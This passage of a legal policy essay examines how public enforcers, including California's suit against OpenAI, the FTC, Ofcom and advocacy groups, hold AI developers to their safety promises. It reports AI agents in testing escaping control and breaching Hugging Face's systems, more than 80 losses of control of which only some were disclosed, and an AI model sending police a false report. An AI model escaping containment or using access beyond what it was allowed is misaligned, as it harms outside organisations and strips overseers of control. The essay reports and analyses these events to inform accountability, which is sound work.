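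Smaller promises can also protect people better if companies keep them. Suppose a company promises ten safeguards but provides only five when nobody can enforce the promise. If a law made it keep its promises and it responded by promising only six, the public would gain one safeguard. If it promised only three, the public would lose two. Nobody has yet measured how many safeguards developers drop because of SB 53. The two companies that wrote less detailed legal documents also kept more detailed voluntary ones.

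A law can set a minimum that limits how far developers can weaken their promises. Dean Ball, who proposed the voluntary certification plan, sees SB 53's flexibility as a possible strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies. In American accounting, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, so a company does not choose the rules for its own audit. A similar body for AI could set minimum safeguards and update them without waiting for a legislature.

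A simpler change would require developers to give notice before weakening their frameworks. If the old rule stayed in force for, say, 60 days after the announcement, a company could still correct a bad rule, but it could not drop a rule the day before a release. The delay would do little harm when a company revised its framework for reasons unrelated to a particular model. The waiting period should apply only to changes that reduce protection, so that a company could adopt different safeguards immediately if a newly discovered danger called for them.

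## Whether public enforcement corrects the failures

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in an early test of whether a public authority can hold an AI developer to its statements about safety. Other authorities have acted over abuse by users, and some advocacy groups have sued developers without waiting for officials. These actions differ in who can bring them and the remedies they can lead to.

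| Who acts | What starts a case | What can follow | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | The attorney general's own decision | Court orders, penalties, repayment | Neglect, including broken promises |
| FTC | The agency's own decision | An order to stop, then penalties for breaking the order | Neglect, and in principle strategic abuse |
| British and European platform regulators | An investigation that the regulator opens | Large fines and changes to the service | Neglect and inconsistency |
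| Non-profit or injured person | A lawsuit, if the law gives them standing | Court orders, and damages under some laws | Neglect by developers and by officials |
| Developer with a legal duty to enforce | The developer learns of a breach | Loss of a licence or account, or a report to the police | Neglect and inconsistency |

### California's case against OpenAI

The case concerns the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models took part in the breach over about two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made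 the attack public.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI could have foreseen this. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without protections that it builds into its public models, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

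The complaint's caption cites two state laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, is a consumer protection statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. The caption cites neither SB 53, California's AI safety law, nor the 2025 agreement under which the state let OpenAI restructure.

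SB 53 would have been a poor basis for the suit. KQED reported that the law's incident-reporting rule expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law also holds OpenAI only to the thinner of its two safety frameworks. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework applies largely to models released outside the company, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released.

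Under consumer law it matters less which document contains a promise. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, including the continuous monitoring described in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. If the court accepts this argument, a developer could still escape liability by promising less everywhere, but not by leaving a detailed promise out of its legal framework while advertising it elsewhere.

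### What the court could order

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A California appeals court accepted a large count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on the number of misleading communications.

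Bonta also asks for the profits from the alleged violations and for an order changing how OpenAI operates. The order may be the more valuable remedy. According to Headwaters Wire, on 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on 1 October. The company chose both dates, but if a judge ordered a pause, OpenAI would need the judge's permission to end it early.

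The consumer law claim has a weakness. MLex (2026) reported that some observers think consumer protection law may not fit accidents in internal testing, because nobody had bought the models involved. Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, much like a person depicted in someone else's fake nude image. California can answer that OpenAI's customers relied on its assurances when they bought other products, but it would then have to connect those assurances to the harm.

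The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it protects the community, whether or not anyone bought anything. Courts disagree about how far such claims extend. A California appeals court decided in 2017 that paint companies had to pay to remove lead paint from older homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court reversed a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

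### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

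Bonta describes that cooperation very differently. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A judge can settle this dispute more easily than the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, since it mostly concerns which documents the company handed over. The court had not ruled on any of these claims by early December.

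The dispute also shows that a public enforcer can bring out information even before it wins. Outsiders learned about the 80 incidents because a state had the power to demand answers. Neither a customer nor a journalist could have forced OpenAI to disclose that number.

### The restructuring agreement

California already had a contract with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and it needed the state to accept its plan to turn its business into a for-profit company with outside shareholders. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, Bonta agreed not to object if OpenAI kept a list of commitments. These are the main ones on safety:

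- When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations.

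The first commitment directly addresses the conflict between private and public interests. In the invented example of the customer who pays $2 million a year, the developer spares the customer to keep that revenue. A director who followed the commitment would ignore the revenue when making a decision about safety. But people who sit on both boards can find it hard to ignore shareholders in one meeting and serve them in the next. As of September 2026, every director of the non-profit except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only the non-profit.

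There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter, its chair, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. The public learned this only because of the trial, and still does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

The July breach exposed the limits of this arrangement because it happened before release, and the agreement's clearest power is to stop a release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but nobody outside knows whether anyone told it about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them was unnecessary. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.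 The group found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, had its own staff to help it follow such events.

California could have sued under the agreement, which sends disputes to the San Francisco court where Bonta filed the complaint. But Bonta would have had to prove what directors considered when making decisions, and the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. The promise of timely information also seems to have achieved little, since Bonta resorted to subpoenas within a year.

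### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

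Under federal law, a business practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Advertising strict monitoring and not providing it could be deceptive. The unfairness rule could apply even to a developer that had promised nothing, though the FTC would have to prove the injury.

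The FTC's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general rules. It can order the company to stop and then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, agreed to an FTC order in 2012 that turned its privacy promises into duties it could not change on its own. It did not pay a penalty until 2019, when it paid $5 billion after the agency accused it of breaking the order.

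The FTC could also help users whose accounts a developer closes unfairly. It used its power over unfair competition against N-Data, and could try to use it against a developer that invoked a safety rule to shut out a rival. Its known demands to AI developers in 2026 concern safety and privacy. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer favours some customers, but the FTC could if it compared how the developer punished large and small ones.

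### Official action over Grok

Regulators moved quickly in January 2026, when Grok was making sexualised images of real people in public.

| Authority | First formal step | Most it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | A fine of 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher; it can also ask a court to block the service |
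| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI to stop two days later | Penalties and court orders under state law |
| European Commission | Opened proceedings against X on 26 January | A fine of 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act |

Ofcom contacted X a week before opening its investigation, and xAI announced its strictest limits mid-month. The timing suggests that official pressure helped, but xAI also faced angry users, bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits, and nobody can separate these causes. Indonesia and Malaysia took the blunter step of temporarily blocking Grok. These actions did not fully solve the problem. Reuters could still get Grok to make such images in early February, after all three authorities in the table had acted.

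The British case also showed a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users share material with each other, so Ofcom could investigate images on X but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app. xAI's policy already covered both. A private rule can apply to a new product on the day it launches, while a regulator may have to wait for a legislature to change the law.

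These investigations can still force X to respond in a way that the victims' complaints could not, since regulators can fine the company a share of its revenue. The European Commission can also examine how X assessed the risks before it made the feature widely available, which matters more than whether it later banned particular users.

### San Francisco's suit against undressing websites

Regulators must be able to find a company before they can put pressure on it. This was harder with websites that used modified open models to create fake nude images from photographs of people. Developers of open models had not sued these sites under the models' licences, but in August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of them. People had visited the 16 sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year.

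Chiu used the Unfair Competition Law, as Bonta later did against OpenAI. The law lets the city attorneys of California's largest cities sue on behalf of the state's people, so victims don't have to wait for the attorney general. Chiu only had to show that the operators' business broke other laws, including those against child sexual abuse material and intimate images published without consent. He did not have to prove that the operators had accepted a licence or that a developer owned a copyright.

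By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. This is one of the clearest successes for public enforcement so far, in an area where private enforcement had done least. But six sites remained, an operator can open a new site under another name, and blocking access from California does not stop people elsewhere from uploading Californians' pictures.

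### When advocacy groups sue

Public officials can neglect a problem too. On 12 November 2026, four days before Bonta's suit, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and one from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that had brought its own suit in September. The groups want the court to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported.

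Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) again relies on the consumer statute. It describes incidents at several companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, a lawsuit after a catastrophe would leave most victims unpaid, so there is good reason to seek a court order beforehand.

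The first obstacle is standing, the right to bring a case. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, while Bonta does not have to show a loss. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to the practice, as long as that time was separate from preparing a lawsuit. The four non-profits could qualify if they had already spent resources helping people deal with unsafe AI, but the companies will probably dispute this.

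The remedy is a second obstacle, because California judges may decline to use this law where an order would require them to settle complex economic policy or do the work of a regulator. An order halting development at five of the world's largest AI companies comes close to that. A judge could more easily order one company to take a specific step, such as keeping its monitoring on during tests. The court had not publicly ruled on the groups' request by early December.

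California's Unfair Competition Law could also give outsiders a way to enforce SB 53. California courts have let private plaintiffs use the law to enforce statutes that gave them no right to sue. SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general. A court might still let someone else seek an order requiring a developer to follow its own framework, but nobody has yet established that it would.

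### Suits brought for profit

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that private rights to sue can attract lawsuits brought mainly for profit. This happened in California under the Unfair Competition Law, which until 2004 let almost anyone sue without having lost anything. The Trevor Law Group used it against more than a thousand small businesses, such as car repair shops and restaurants, over minor breaches of regulations and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. The attorney general sued the firm, and its lawyers gave up their licences in 2003. The following year, voters changed the law to require a financial loss.

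Illinois offers evidence for both sides. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court decided that every scan could count as a separate violation, which the restaurant chain White Castle estimated could make it owe its employees more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. But the same law let civil liberties groups sue Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition database from billions of online photographs. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to the database to most private companies in the United States.

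The warning applies less to the four non-profits. They ask only for a court order, and private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under the Unfair Competition Law. Their lawyers might recover fees, but generally only if they win something important for the public. A right to sue for fixed damages over every breach of an acceptable use policy would be much riskier. If damages were $1,000 per breach, a lawyer who found 10,000 harmless breaches could threaten the developer with a $10 million claim and demand a settlement.

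A legislature could limit damages to people who suffered a specific harm, such as those shown in a fake nude image, and let other groups seek only court orders. That would compensate the people with the most reason to sue without rewarding anyone for finding technical breaches.

### Laws that require developers to act

A law can make a safety measure mandatory instead of letting more people sue. American law already requires online providers to report apparent cases of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about them. A very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The reports that xAI and Anthropic count among their achievements are therefore partly a legal duty. However, the law does not require providers to search for such material, and a developer can send a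 poor report.

No equally clear rule covers most threats of violence. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by the shooter on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI has said it closed the account months before the attack but did not think the activity met its standard for telling the police. Closing the account enforced OpenAI's rule but did not warn the people in danger.

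China's 2023 rules on generative AI are broader. They require providers to act against any illegal use they discover, keep records and report to the authorities. This removes most of the discretion providers could use to protect a valuable customer. But the same rules forbid content that undermines state power or the socialist system, so providers must also act against people whose only offence is political speech. A duty like this would also do little to help Klyman's harm reduction charity, which breaks the letter of a rule while helping people.

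California's AI Transparency Act imposes a narrower duty on developers. Their licences must require companies to keep the hidden marker in generated content, and a developer must revoke a company's licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled the marker. The legislature postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

Revoking a licence achieves little by itself if the company has the weights and a court would not enforce the licence. The Act partly solves this by letting the attorney general, a city attorney or a county lawyer ask a court to make the company stop using the system. The company's duty to stop comes from the statute, so the company cannot escape it by showing that the developer owns no copyright in the weights. The licence then serves mainly to identify which companies have lost permission. The Act is harder to apply to someone who obtained a copy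 without any licence, like B in the distillation example.

The 96-hour deadline also starts only when the developer learns that the marker is gone. A developer that doesn't check its licensees may never have to revoke a licence, so the duty could discourage it from looking. A legislature could fix this by requiring random checks. Letting officials act against anyone who removes the marker, whatever licence that person holds, would also help.

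Mandatory enforcement works best where a breach is easy to identify and almost nobody should be allowed to commit it. Abuse images meet both conditions, and a hidden marker is also easy to test for. A ban on "misleading" content would be a bad candidate, because a developer that feared penalties for missing a breach would punish too many users.

### Whether officials choose more fairly than companies

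OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has some basis. Bonta sued only OpenAI, but Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Johnson reports that groups including METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious, and an official with limited staff has to choose which case to bring first. California's response if it finds similar conduct at another company would be better evidence of whether it singled OpenAI out.

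Bonta has also used discretion in OpenAI's favour. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes how more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged him in May 2026 to revisit the restructuring deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. Six months later Bonta sued over a different problem. The coalition could not force the attorney general to act, just as the people in Grok's pictures could not force xAI to act.

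Party politics does not explain the cases against OpenAI very well. Bonta is a Democrat, but Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm linked to ChatGPT. Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation in April, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers about the Hugging Face breach, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

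Having many enforcers creates its own inconsistency. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation. That is four times California's figure. Developers argue that they cannot follow 50 sets of rules for one product. Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, but rejected it in July 2025 after Bonta and others opposed it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

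A single federal law would make enforcement more uniform, but it would also remove the states' ability to act when the federal government does not. California's choice of an old consumer statute may protect its case from such a law, because a federal law aimed at state AI rules would more easily displace SB 53 than a general ban on deceiving customers.

Companies can also try to shape public rules to their advantage. After the breach, OpenAI proposed stricter requirements for developers in California. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that the cost of complying could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. The requirements may still be good. A legislature could reduce the advantage to established developers by tying the heaviest duties to a model's abilities, so a small company with a weak model would not have to pay for them.

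### What judges can correct

Defenders of public enforcement answer that courts can review what officials do. The strongest test of this answer came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It let the company restore them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order that month had disclaimed one.

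For 19 days, the order stopped every customer from using the two models, including those who had broken no rule. A private developer could hardly do more damage to a competitor. Anthropic would also have struggled to challenge the order in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that such an order violates the Constitution, but that is harder than showing that an agency ignored evidence or gave poor reasons.

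The same government's request that OpenAI limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 was even harder to review, because OpenAI agreed and there was no order for a judge to examine. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. When officials rely on private requests and unpublished standards, the public can check little more than when a developer closes an account without explanation.

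Courts have done better when officials used ordinary powers to punish critics. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that had criticised X, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for protected speech. In March 2026 another judge temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic over its refusal to drop limits on military use, also on grounds of retaliation. But the next month an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could challenge the government in court, an option most users lack after a ban.

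Judicial review works much less well when an agency fails to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not second-guess an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The FTC can also cancel an order it has already obtained. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that it accused of helping users produce fake reviews, but in December 2025 it cancelled the order, saying it burdened innovation. Competitors and readers of fake reviews had no easy way to stop the cancellation.

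When a public enforcer gives up, a second enforcer offers more protection than a judge does. If the FTC gives up, a state can still sue under its own consumer law. If the state gives up too, someone who has lost money may be able to sue, but someone who has lost only privacy usually needs a legislature to give them the right to sue.
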